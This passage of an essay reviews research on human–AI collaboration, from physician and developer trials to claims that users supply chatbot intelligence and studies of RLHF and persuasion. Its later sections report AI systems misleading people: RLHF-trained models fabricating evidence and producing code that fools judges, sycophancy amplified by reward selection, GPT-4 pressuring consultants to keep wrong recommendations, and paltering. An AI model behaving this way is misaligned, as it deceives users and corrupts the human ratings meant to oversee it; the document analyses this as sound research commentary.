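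The physicians were more likely to accept an answer from CORA, right or wrong, when a source seemed to support it. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it and in 34% if not. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support CORA and in 2 of 25 where none did. The sources were not randomly assigned, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been more tempting even without them.

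The study had no group of physicians who reconsidered their answers without CORA. This probably matters little, because all 110 corrections came on questions that CORA had answered correctly. A larger limitation is that CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout. The same system scored 93.0% with GPT-5 on a wider set of these questions, so physicians would have fewer of its mistakes to catch.

Clinical practice has obstacles that multiple-choice questions don't. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most patients. They randomly gave 52 officers a record system with AI advice and 51 the same system without it. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting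 for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

Part of the reason may be that the officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert, and rated about 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought the officers' choice to follow the advice or depart from it was justified in only 28.4% of the cases.

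However, treatment rarely failed in either group, so there was little room for improvement. The AI did improve the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, as judged by experts. The trial can't show synergy because it didn't test the AI alone. Such a test would be hard to design because the AI depends on an officer to examine the patient and write down the findings.

### Developers who felt faster than they were

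Physicians ended up with more correct answers, but in METR's first trial of software developers, AI slowed the work and the developers didn't notice.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers list 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The measure was:

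change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also expected a reduction, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

These developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, so they knew a lot that the AI didn't. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't extend to programmers on small or unfamiliar projects, and the tools date from early 2025.

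METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported the results alongside the earlier one:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newer figures suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero, and selection effects make the figures hard to trust. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had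 taken.

The experiment thus lost the people and tasks that AI probably helps most. METR thinks developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

METR (2025) considered the gap between perceived and measured speed a much more robust lesson from the first trial than the slowdown itself. The gap may exist because working with AI takes less effort, as some developers reported, and easier work may feel faster.

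This makes later self-reports hard to interpret. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Using records instead of memory doesn't fully solve the problem. METR (2026) also had a model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, but METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. For example, if a person asks an agent for a chart that would take three hours to make by hand, the estimate counts those hours as saved even if she would never have made the chart herself.

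### How people divide the work in ordinary chats

Experimenters usually set who does what, with the AI advising and the person deciding. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how people divide the work when they choose for themselves, using 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from two weeks in April and May 2026. An AI model labelled the conversations.

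In 72% of the conversations, the person led and the AI assisted. The AI did the work with little or no human involvement in 18.2%. That share was higher for making presentations (58.7%) than for personal medical guidance (4.9%). The sample excludes Anthropic's agents, Claude Code and Cowork, so it probably understates how much work people hand over completely.

Although users led the work, most stated vague goals, and 41% of conversations got the lowest score for breaking the task into parts. Something slowed the user's progress in 49.7% of all conversations. The model's limits or mistakes were the cause in 38.6% of these conversations. In another 42.0%, the user left something out and the model then misread the request. The user alone was responsible in the rest.

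People usually tried to fix the problem. The friction led to clarification, progress or learning in 81.5% of conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning, and in 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error. Rewording the same request was less successful. But a user who can challenge the reasoning probably knows the subject, and might have got a good result anyway. The labels describe what happened in the conversations, but don't show what caused it or whether the final answer was right.

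The labels may also be unreliable. The researchers developed each label by comparing the model's labeling of ten conversations with their own. Agreement was 56% at first, so they revised the model's instructions until it reached 100%. Because they used the same ten conversations to make the revisions, this is weak evidence that the labels are accurate on the other 250,000.

Users seemed more careful when more was at stake. Conversations grew from 6.5 turns on the least serious tasks to 12.4 on the most serious, and the share of users who took the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. However, users reworked the output less and asked for explanations more on the most serious tasks than on the tier below. Shao and colleagues worry that this weakens oversight. Asking for explanations could equally be a sensible way to check advice about a contract, although Berger and colleagues' results suggest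 that explanations may not help users who never learn whether the advice was right.

### What makes human input worth having

The people who gain the most from AI are often those with the least expertise to contribute. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those who used a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, AI support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists but did not significantly improve expert specialists' decisions.

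Those are large gains, but a student with no idea of the diagnosis could have got it right just by copying the model. Her score would then equal the model's, and she would add nothing. A student who sometimes overrules the model without good reason does worse than the model alone.

The same analyst can help, do nothing or do harm, depending on how she handles disagreements with the AI that scores 90%:

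| What she does when they disagree | Team's score | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 90 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 75 | −15 |
| Overrules 3 of the 6 wrong answers she could correct and 2 of the 36 right ones | 91 | +1 |

Even the careful policy gains only one point, and it becomes harder to follow as the AI improves. If the AI scored 98% and she still scored 60%, the AI would be wrong in two of every 100 cases, and she would know the right answer in only about one of them. She would also disagree with about 39 of its right answers, and overruling two of those would lose more points than she could gain.

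She can also contribute without judging the AI's answers. If she tells the agent about the relocated shops before it starts, she raises its score without having to choose between its answer and hers. Dividing the work also leaves fewer disagreements to settle, because each side does its own part. She can help in either way even if the AI is better overall, as long as she knows or can do something it can't.

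## The argument that users supply the intelligence they see

Some critics argue that users help AI systems without noticing, and that much of the intelligence people see in a chatbot is their own. The help they describe differs from that of an analyst who tells her agent that two shops have moved, because she knows she is helping.

The suspicion that users supply the intelligence they see in chatbots is almost as old as chatbots. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, looked for keywords in what a user typed and applied simple rules to turn them into a reply. If a user mentioned her mother, it might ask her to say more about her family. The program held no information about mothers beyond those rules, so any understanding users saw in it came from the users themselves. Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion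 of understanding". *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) applies this warning to today's chatbots.

### A chatbot as a mirror

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) looked at three interviews with language models that had led to very different conclusions about the models' intelligence. He suggested that the models' apparent intelligence might mirror the interviewer's own, and called this a reverse Turing test. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a person exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Sejnowski's version, the conversation reveals how intelligent the interviewer is.

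A language model produces text that fits the text it receives, so an expert's question tends to draw an expert-sounding reply. Sejnowski says that when he talks to ChatGPT, another neuroscientist seems to be answering, according to the Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023). The reply can also reflect a mistake in the question. When a user asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave a time in hours and minutes. But if the user first told it to answer "nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it answered "nonsense" to this one.

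The Channel example is weaker support for the mirror than it seems. The instruction didn't say which questions were nonsense, so GPT-3 had to pick this one out itself. The user gave it permission to object, but not the knowledge that nobody can walk across the sea. (A fair test would also check that it didn't answer "nonsense" to sensible questions.)

The argument that models mirror their users is stronger for conversations about a model's inner life. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Reinecke and colleagues point out that he had told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, then asked whether that was true. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *Alright, so here are my comments…* that LaMDA would report a completely different inner experience if someone prompted it differently.

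Sejnowski also compares chatbots to bicycles, which are wonderful for people who can ride them and dangerous for people who can't. This claim differs from the mirror comparison because a bicycle lets a skilled rider go faster than she could on foot, while a mirror adds nothing to what it reflects.

### A chatbot as a psychic

In 2023, Baldur Bjarnason, a software engineer and writer, made a harsher comparison, to cold reading, the technique psychics use to seem to know things about strangers. A psychic might tell a client that she is often hard on herself, which most people think is true of them. The client remembers an occasion that fits and concludes that the psychic has insight into her life. Psychologists call it *subjective validation* when people judge a statement to be accurate because they can relate it to themselves.

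Bjarnason argues that chatbots reproduce the psychic's act in six steps:

1. The audience selects itself. Sceptics seldom go to psychics, and people who doubt AI are less likely to use chatbots.
2. Publicity sets expectations. Users have heard that these systems are nearly intelligent, and the word "hallucination" gives them an excuse for errors.
3. The user provides the context. A psychic has to work out what kind of person the client is, but a chatbot gets a prompt. Many users take the first answer and leave, while others stay to talk.
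4. The user tests the chatbot on herself. The reply seems to be about her situation, though Bjarnason considers it just a statistically likely response to text like hers.
5. The conversation becomes a loop. She asks more questions and does the work of making each reply fit.
6. She leaves convinced that the chatbot can reason, and tells other people.

Bjarnason doesn't think anyone designed chatbots to write the way psychics talk. AI companies train chatbots partly on ratings from people who often lack the time or knowledge to check facts. He suspects that these raters reward answers that sound right, which teaches the models this style. He reports no experiment to support this explanation.

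The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLMs aren’t very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, calls Bjarnason's analysis "both damning and correct". Marcus already thought that the models' errors made their limits obvious, and he wanted to know why so many people took the models seriously. Bjarnason's account answers that question, but it isn't evidence of the limits, because people can form a belief for bad reasons and still be right.

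A story in Bjarnason's essay suggests a way to test the comparison. An astrologer's client responded enthusiastically to a horoscope, but he later realised that he had cast it completely wrongly, so even by the rules of astrology the reading wasn't hers. The equivalent test for chatbots would be to swap the replies to two users without telling them. The analyst might well accept somebody else's answer if she had asked for advice about stress at work, but she would notice at once if she had asked for a query to total the northern sales and got one that counts hospital beds.

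Bjarnason also allows only two explanations of chatbots' apparent intelligence: either the industry has created a new kind of mind, or the intelligence is an illusion in the user's head. But a program can be good at a task without having a mind. Chess programs have beaten world champions, and people could accept the results without deciding whether the programs think.

### A questioner who knows the answer

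*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) makes a narrower, more testable argument. When a model gets a planning problem wrong, people often give it hints and let it retry until the plan works. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans. The model may only be guessing, while a person who can recognise a correct plan steers it towards one, perhaps without meaning to. In his view, the person then deserves the credit and the blame for the accuracy of the result.

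Even a fairly weak model can look good this way. GPT-4 produced correct plans for 30% of problems in Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being correct, a user who rejected every wrong plan would see a correct one within five attempts 83% of the time.

Kambhampati proposes three questions about any success that comes from repeated prompting: whether a person or a program writes the follow-up prompts, who confirms that the final answer is correct, and whether the prompts add knowledge about the problem or only tell the model to try again. An earlier version of his essay, in Communications of the ACM, made the same charge against "chain-of-thought" prompting. That term, which the later version drops, usually means having a model write out its reasoning, which doesn't require anyone to correct it.

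A model can also leave the difficult part of planning to the user. A model's wedding plan might list booking a venue and sending invitations, and a sensible reader will know not to send the invitations until the venue confirms the date. Kambhampati found that several papers claiming that models could plan either used tasks where conflicts between steps didn't matter or relied on people to resolve them.

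Unlike Bjarnason, he thinks models contribute something valuable, because they are very good at suggesting candidate solutions. He would let a program check the plans and write the follow-up prompts, so nobody has to know the answer.

His group also disguised the names of the actions and objects in its planning problems. GPT-4's performance collapsed, although ordinary planning software had no trouble. This is evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar wording, and therefore on what other people had written, but it doesn't show that the user was supplying the plan.

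### The shared argument

The three versions have a common core:

1. People readily see intelligence in anything that converses fluently.
2. A chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, including her knowledge, her assumptions and her corrections.
3. Users rarely notice how much they contribute by prompting, interpreting and choosing.
4. A conversation can therefore seem intelligent even if the chatbot has little ability of its own.
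5. The intelligence people see in chatbots therefore comes mostly from the users.

There is good evidence that conversation is a poor test of intelligence. Jones and Bergen (2026) found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that people did no better than chance at telling three AI systems from humans in short conversations. The systems passed as human only "when suitably prompted", so somebody had told them how to behave. Jones and Bergen say the result raises questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

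The final step doesn't follow, though. If conversations can mislead, they are weak evidence of ability, but the ability may still be there. *AI and its consequences for the written word* likewise notes that inferring intelligence from a well-written answer isn't logically valid, but that the conclusion may still be correct.

Bjarnason and Marcus accept the final step. Sejnowski raises it as a possibility, and Kambhampati's point about steering applies only to users who know the answer. If the final step is true in general, a system's competence should fall towards zero when the user doesn't know the answer, when there is no user, or when software scores the result.

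### What expectations change

In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab and colleagues tested how much users' beliefs about AI matter. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*, 300 people each talked to a chatbot for 10 to 30 minutes and then judged how well it worked as a mental health companion.

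The researchers told some participants that the chatbot had no motives, some that it had learned to be empathetic, and some that it was manipulative and would act kindly to sell them a service. Half of the participants talked to a chatbot that used GPT-3 and half to ELIZA, and people using the same program were given different descriptions of it.

Most people's experiences with the GPT-3 chatbot matched what they had heard about it. Those who thought it cared about them also found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Some of the difference was in the conversations. Pataranutaporn explains that people who expected a caring chatbot became more positive towards it, and its replies then became more positive too. When people expected manipulation, both they and the chatbot's replies became more negative.

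The descriptions had no such effect with ELIZA. If people had merely imagined the qualities they expected, they should have imagined them in ELIZA too. This suggests that expectations worked partly through GPT-3's ability to adapt to what people wrote, which fits Sejnowski's mirror better than Bjarnason's psychic. However, ELIZA may have been too crude to impress anyone, whatever they had heard about it.

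The participants rated their own experience, so the study measured how competent the chatbot seemed. We can't tell from it whether people who expected a caring chatbot got better advice. Seeing a caring motive may have led people to give high ratings, but a helpful conversation may also have led them to conclude that the chatbot cared. Comparing the three descriptions avoids that problem.

Reinecke and colleagues describe a similar effect among participants who searched for other beings in an empty virtual forest. People who believed they had a 95% chance of meeting one reported more sightings than people who believed they had a 5% chance. The experimenters could call every sighting false because they had built the forest empty, but with a chatbot, somebody has to check whether it has the intelligence users see in it.

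### Whether sophisticated prompts get better answers

Sejnowski proposed testing the mirror hypothesis by rating the intelligence of both interviewers and models and checking whether the ratings correlate. Anthropic has since published a similar comparison. For *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the prompts and responses in conversations from November 2025. The education level of Claude's responses tended to match that of the users' prompts. The correlation is above 0.92, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half after analyzing Claude's real-world failure rates*.

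That figure compares countries, and averages can correlate far more strongly than the individual conversations behind them. Take an invented case in which countries' averages differ with a standard deviation of one year of schooling, while conversations within a country vary with a standard deviation of three years. Suppose that a prompt and its response have only the country's average in common. The correlation for single conversations is the variance between countries divided by the total variance:

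1² ÷ (1² + 3²) = 0.10

Averaging 1,000 conversations per country removes almost all of the individual variation, and the correlation rises:

1 ÷ (1 + 9/1,000) = 0.99

So a correlation above 0.92 between countries doesn't measure how closely Claude matches any particular user. The actual correlation for single conversations is probably well above 0.10, because technical questions usually get technical answers.

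Differences in what people ask for could also explain part of the pattern. Appel and colleagues found that people used Claude for coursework most in the countries with the lowest income per person, while rich countries had the highest rates of personal use. A question about differential equations needs an advanced answer no matter who asks it. Claude also rated both sides of each conversation, so a prompt that sounded educated may have made the reply seem more educated too.

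Even if a model's responses closely matched every user, that wouldn't show that the intelligence came from the users. A good doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague and to a child, and we count this as a skill. Sejnowski's test would show a strong correlation both for a system that adapts to its users, as a good teacher does, and for one that only mirrors them.

A better test would hold the problem constant. Researchers could write the same medical question in a specialist's language and in a layperson's, with the same facts in both, and mark only whether the answer is right. If the model only reflects the user's intelligence, the layperson should get a worse answer, rather than the same answer in simpler words, as a good doctor would give. The Decoder presents the finding under the heading "Better prompts lead to better answers", but years of schooling measure how hard a text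 is to read, not whether it is correct.

Other data do suggest that skilled users get more from the models. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses, even though they attempted higher-value tasks. But experienced users might be the ones for whom Claude worked well from the start, since people who get poor results tend to stop using it.

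### What happens without the user

When GPT-6 Astra proved conjectures of Erdős, nobody knew the answers, no person talked to the model while it worked, and software checked its formal proofs. Astra solved only a few of the 68 conjectures, but no user could have supplied those proofs. It also scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the minimal harness and no instructions.

Models also sometimes supply knowledge that their users lack, which a mirror couldn't do. In the trial with medical students described earlier, most of those with a model diagnosed a rare disease that nobody diagnosed without one. The students supplied the details of the case, but most of them can't have supplied the diagnosis. And when 46 physicians worked with the CORA system, they scored lower than CORA did alone, so on balance their judgement reduced the number of right answers.

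Human judges were also stricter than software in several studies. We would expect the opposite if competence were mainly an impression in people's minds. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed its tests, and an AI judge approved nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as people did. But these people inspected the work carefully, and a user enjoying a conversation may be much easier to please.

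A defender of the argument can reply that people still made these results possible by choosing the problems, building the software and writing the text that the models learned from. This is true, but it is a different claim from saying that users supply the intelligence they see. Stating a conjecture is a human contribution, but it doesn't provide the proof. The training text comes from humanity in general, so its influence can't show that the *user* supplied what she saw.

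Kambhampati wrote in April 2025 that true discoveries require going beyond "humanity's knowledge closure", which models can't do, according to PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities, researchers argue*. In logic, the closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them. In that sense, every proof from accepted axioms is inside the closure, and human mathematicians don't go beyond it either. If he means only what people have already worked out, then Astra's proofs of open conjectures go beyond it, unless somebody had already published them unnoticed.

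The critics were also writing about much weaker systems. Sejnowski discussed GPT-3 and LaMDA, and Kambhampati's planning results go no further than GPT-4. They may have been right about how much those models depended on their users. But steering doesn't easily explain GPT-4's 30% score on Blocks World, because the model got that score before anyone gave it hints. Kambhampati attributed the score to memory instead.

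Performance often falls when the human contribution disappears. Agents lose 40 points or more when a brief omits something important, and Claude Code sessions with apparent novices reached verified success about half as often as sessions with more expert users. The two research agents that worked for six days without guidance wrote papers that their graders rejected. But each of these agents also did a lot of work on its own, including running hundreds of experiments.

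### Where the argument still applies

Steering remains a serious problem whenever an expert works with a model until the answer is right and then reports that the model solved the problem. A mathematician who rejects four flawed proofs and accepts the fifth has contributed her judgement, and perhaps the main idea. Kambhampati's questions are a good way to find out what she contributed, but answering them requires the whole conversation, including the failed attempts, because the published answer alone won't show who noticed the flaws.

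Conversations about a chatbot's own feelings are also open to the objection, because nobody can score the answers. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) applies the mirror idea to consciousness, arguing that people recognise a mind in a chatbot partly because what they recognise came from their own idea of a mind. Astra's proofs don't count against this argument, since a system might prove a theorem without experiencing anything.

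Personal advice is the most common case where the argument is still persuasive. If the analyst asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, there is no correct answer to check the advice against, and she is likely to judge it by how well it fits what she already feels. The chatbot also has only her account of the job. If she describes her manager as unreasonable, a reply that agrees with her may seem perceptive but contain nothing she hadn't put into the question. A friend who had met the manager could disagree with her about the facts.

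She can test this kind of advice with a small version of Pfungst's experiment. In a new conversation, she describes the quarrel from her manager's side, keeping the events the same but reversing the complaint. If the chatbot now sides with the manager, its first answer mostly reflected who was asking.

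## Persuasive answers and mistaken judgements of competence

A chatbot can also seem more capable than it is because it writes convincingly. Bjarnason suspected that training teaches chatbots to write this way, and other researchers have since tested parts of the idea.

If people reward answers that convince them, training should make a model more convincing, either by making it right more often or by making it sound right more often. Ratings rise in both cases, and raters may not be able to tell which has happened.

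### A rating that mixes correctness and persuasion

A simple model of a judge's rating is:

rating = correctness + b × persuasiveness

The number b is the weight that the judge gives, knowingly or not, to how convincing an answer is. Suppose that correctness and persuasiveness both run from 0 to 100 and that b is 0.3. Two invented models then start from the same place and go through different training:

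| | Correctness | Persuasiveness | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 72 |
| Training improves persuasion only | 60 | 70 | 81 |
| Training improves correctness only | 69 | 40 | 81 |

The ratings alone show the same 9-point gain in both cases. Training tends to improve whatever raises the rating most easily. With b at 0.3, one point of correctness raises the rating as much as about 3.3 points of persuasiveness, so a model will mostly learn to persuade if persuasiveness is more than 3.3 times as easy to improve. This is more likely on hard problems, where it may be easier to produce a persuasive answer than a correct one.

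The weight b depends on the judge and the task. It should be close to zero for someone who can run the code or look up the answer, and high for someone with three minutes and no way to check. The formula treats persuasion as equally useful to every answer, although wrong answers probably depend on it more.

Many AI companies use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model learns from people's choices, it can also learn their mistakes.

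Even picking among finished answers can have this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a method that draws several candidate answers and returns the one with the highest reward. The paper defines *sycophancy* as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. Suppose 30% of a model's candidates agree with a user's mistake and the reward model always scores agreement highest. If the method picks the best of eight candidates, the chance that the user gets an answer agreeing with her is:

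1 − 0.7^8 = 94%

The model knows exactly what it knew before, and most of its candidates still disagree with her.

### An early test and its disputed result

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a coding problem. The researchers trained small models on rewards meant to imitate human approval. They then asked 45 people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. The judges had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program.

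Correctness barely changed, but the judges approved more of the outputs and made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Mistaken verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
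| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Random guessing between two answers gives the wrong verdict half the time, so the judges in the top row did worse than chance after the training. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they hadn't become lazier.

The trained models made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics, and argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained models' programs were harder to read, so judges relied on a few tests of their own, which even faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

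When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often. This suggests that the misleading answers resulted from the original reward rather than from training in general.

The result is in serious doubt, though. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs for one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

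The percentages in the table therefore can't serve as estimates of the effects of ordinary RLHF. The experiment probably still shows that a badly designed reward can produce answers that fool careful people, because the judges accepted more wrong outputs, whatever caused the models to write them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compares a model before and after RLHF. After the training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to give a false impression. These results alone don't show that evaluators gave higher ratings because of the misleading language.

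### Removing style from chatbot rankings

Wen and colleagues took one of their rewards from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Companies cite its rankings as evidence of progress, so it matters whether voters prefer better answers or just longer and neater ones.

The site's operators can't check every answer, but they can estimate how much the votes depend on visible style. An ordinary ranking gives each model a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict how often one beats the other. *Style control* adds terms for the style of the two answers:

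log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + c × difference in style

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. Style here means features software can count, such as length, headings, lists and bold type. A model's answers vary in length and formatting between prompts, so the votes can be used to estimate the effect of style, c, separately from the models' strengths.

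Suppose a model beats its rival in 60% of votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41. Its answers are longer, and based on all the votes, that extra length is worth an estimated 0.32. Subtracting this leaves 0.09, or a win rate of about 52%, so most of the model's lead came from writing longer answers.

This correction works only for the features it includes. A confident tone, a made-up statistic or a flattering opening would still count towards a model's strength. The correction can also remove too much, since some answers are longer because they cover something the rival left out. Style control therefore makes it harder to climb the rankings through formatting, but the votes still don't measure correctness.

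### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Questioning an AI's answer can lead the AI to defend it, though people often expect questioning to expose weak reasoning. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and found that GPT-4 defended its recommendation more intensely the harder the consultants pushed back.

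The AI first added statistics and other information to support its answer. If the consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered her and assured her that it was being open, but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider range of appeals, and the conversation began to sound like a sales pitch.

The researchers sorted these tactics into Aristotle's three kinds of persuasion. Appeals to credibility included displaying calculations, calling errors minor and blaming the user for missing data. Appeals to logic included comparisons and precise figures. Appeals to emotion included agreeing with the consultant and writing "we".

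These categories are so broad that an honest explanation could count as all three kinds of persuasion. A good analyst asked to justify a recommendation will probably show the calculations, cite figures and acknowledge a fair point. To distinguish honest explanation from persuasion, researchers would need to check whether the figures were sound and whether GPT-4 defended wrong recommendations as strongly as right ones. Walsh reports that it pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but not how often this happened or how many consultants gave in.

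The consultants also decided when to push back. Those who kept pushing back may have had the worst answers or the hardest questions, and every tactic is more likely to appear in a longer conversation. A stronger design would randomly assign the same challenges to right and wrong answers, then record which answers GPT-4 changed and which the consultants accepted.

*Are You Sure?* (2023) found nearly the opposite problem, with models often performing worse when users challenged them. The type of challenge may explain the difference, because a model is more likely to defend its answer when asked for reasons and to back down when told it is wrong. Either way, the user learns little from the model's reaction if it doesn't depend on whether the answer was right.

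### A quiz with paid persuaders

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how persuasion affects accuracy. Participants took a ten-question quiz, some alone and some while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers could also earn bonuses, so they had a reason to resist bad advice.

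| | Share of right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Human persuader arguing for the right answer | 78.0% | |
| Human persuader arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% | |
| Human persuader, all questions | about 70% | 75.3% |
| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% | |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% | |
| Claude, all questions | about 69% | 78.9% |

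The figures for all questions average the two directions, which were assigned at random and were about equally common. People who talked to Claude got slightly fewer answers right than people working alone but were 12 points more confident. Some of that confidence may have come from spending longer on each question, since people with a persuader had to wait at least two minutes before moving on, while people working alone had to wait only 20 seconds. The effect isn't unique to AI, since human persuaders also raised confidence without raising overall accuracy.

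When instructed to argue for the truth, Claude raised people's accuracy by about 4 points more than human persuaders did, and when instructed to argue against the truth, it lowered accuracy by about 7 points more. About 91% of the people who talked to Claude believed their partner was an AI, so few of them could have followed its advice because they mistook it for a person.

By design, the quiz had Claude mislead people on half of the questions, which a normal assistant isn't instructed to do. Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank by about a point with each question, perhaps because people learned to distrust it. The experiment shows how persuasive skill can affect people's judgement, but not how often they face that risk in ordinary use.

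### Why more claims persuade people

Two large experiments on political opinions suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models about political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

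That prompt also made some models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers also tried picking the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, much like the method in the sycophancy example. In the open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

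The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Across all conditions, 81% of claims were accurate. The inaccuracy seems to come from making many claims quickly.

Listeners may still hear far more falsehoods as a result. In an average conversation, the AI made 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or roughly 4.7 true claims and 0.9 false ones. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, it made 22.1, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or roughly 15.5 true claims and 6.6 false ones.

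*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who persuade professionally or in competition. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, chatted with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the shifts in agreement with those after a chat unrelated to politics.

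| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

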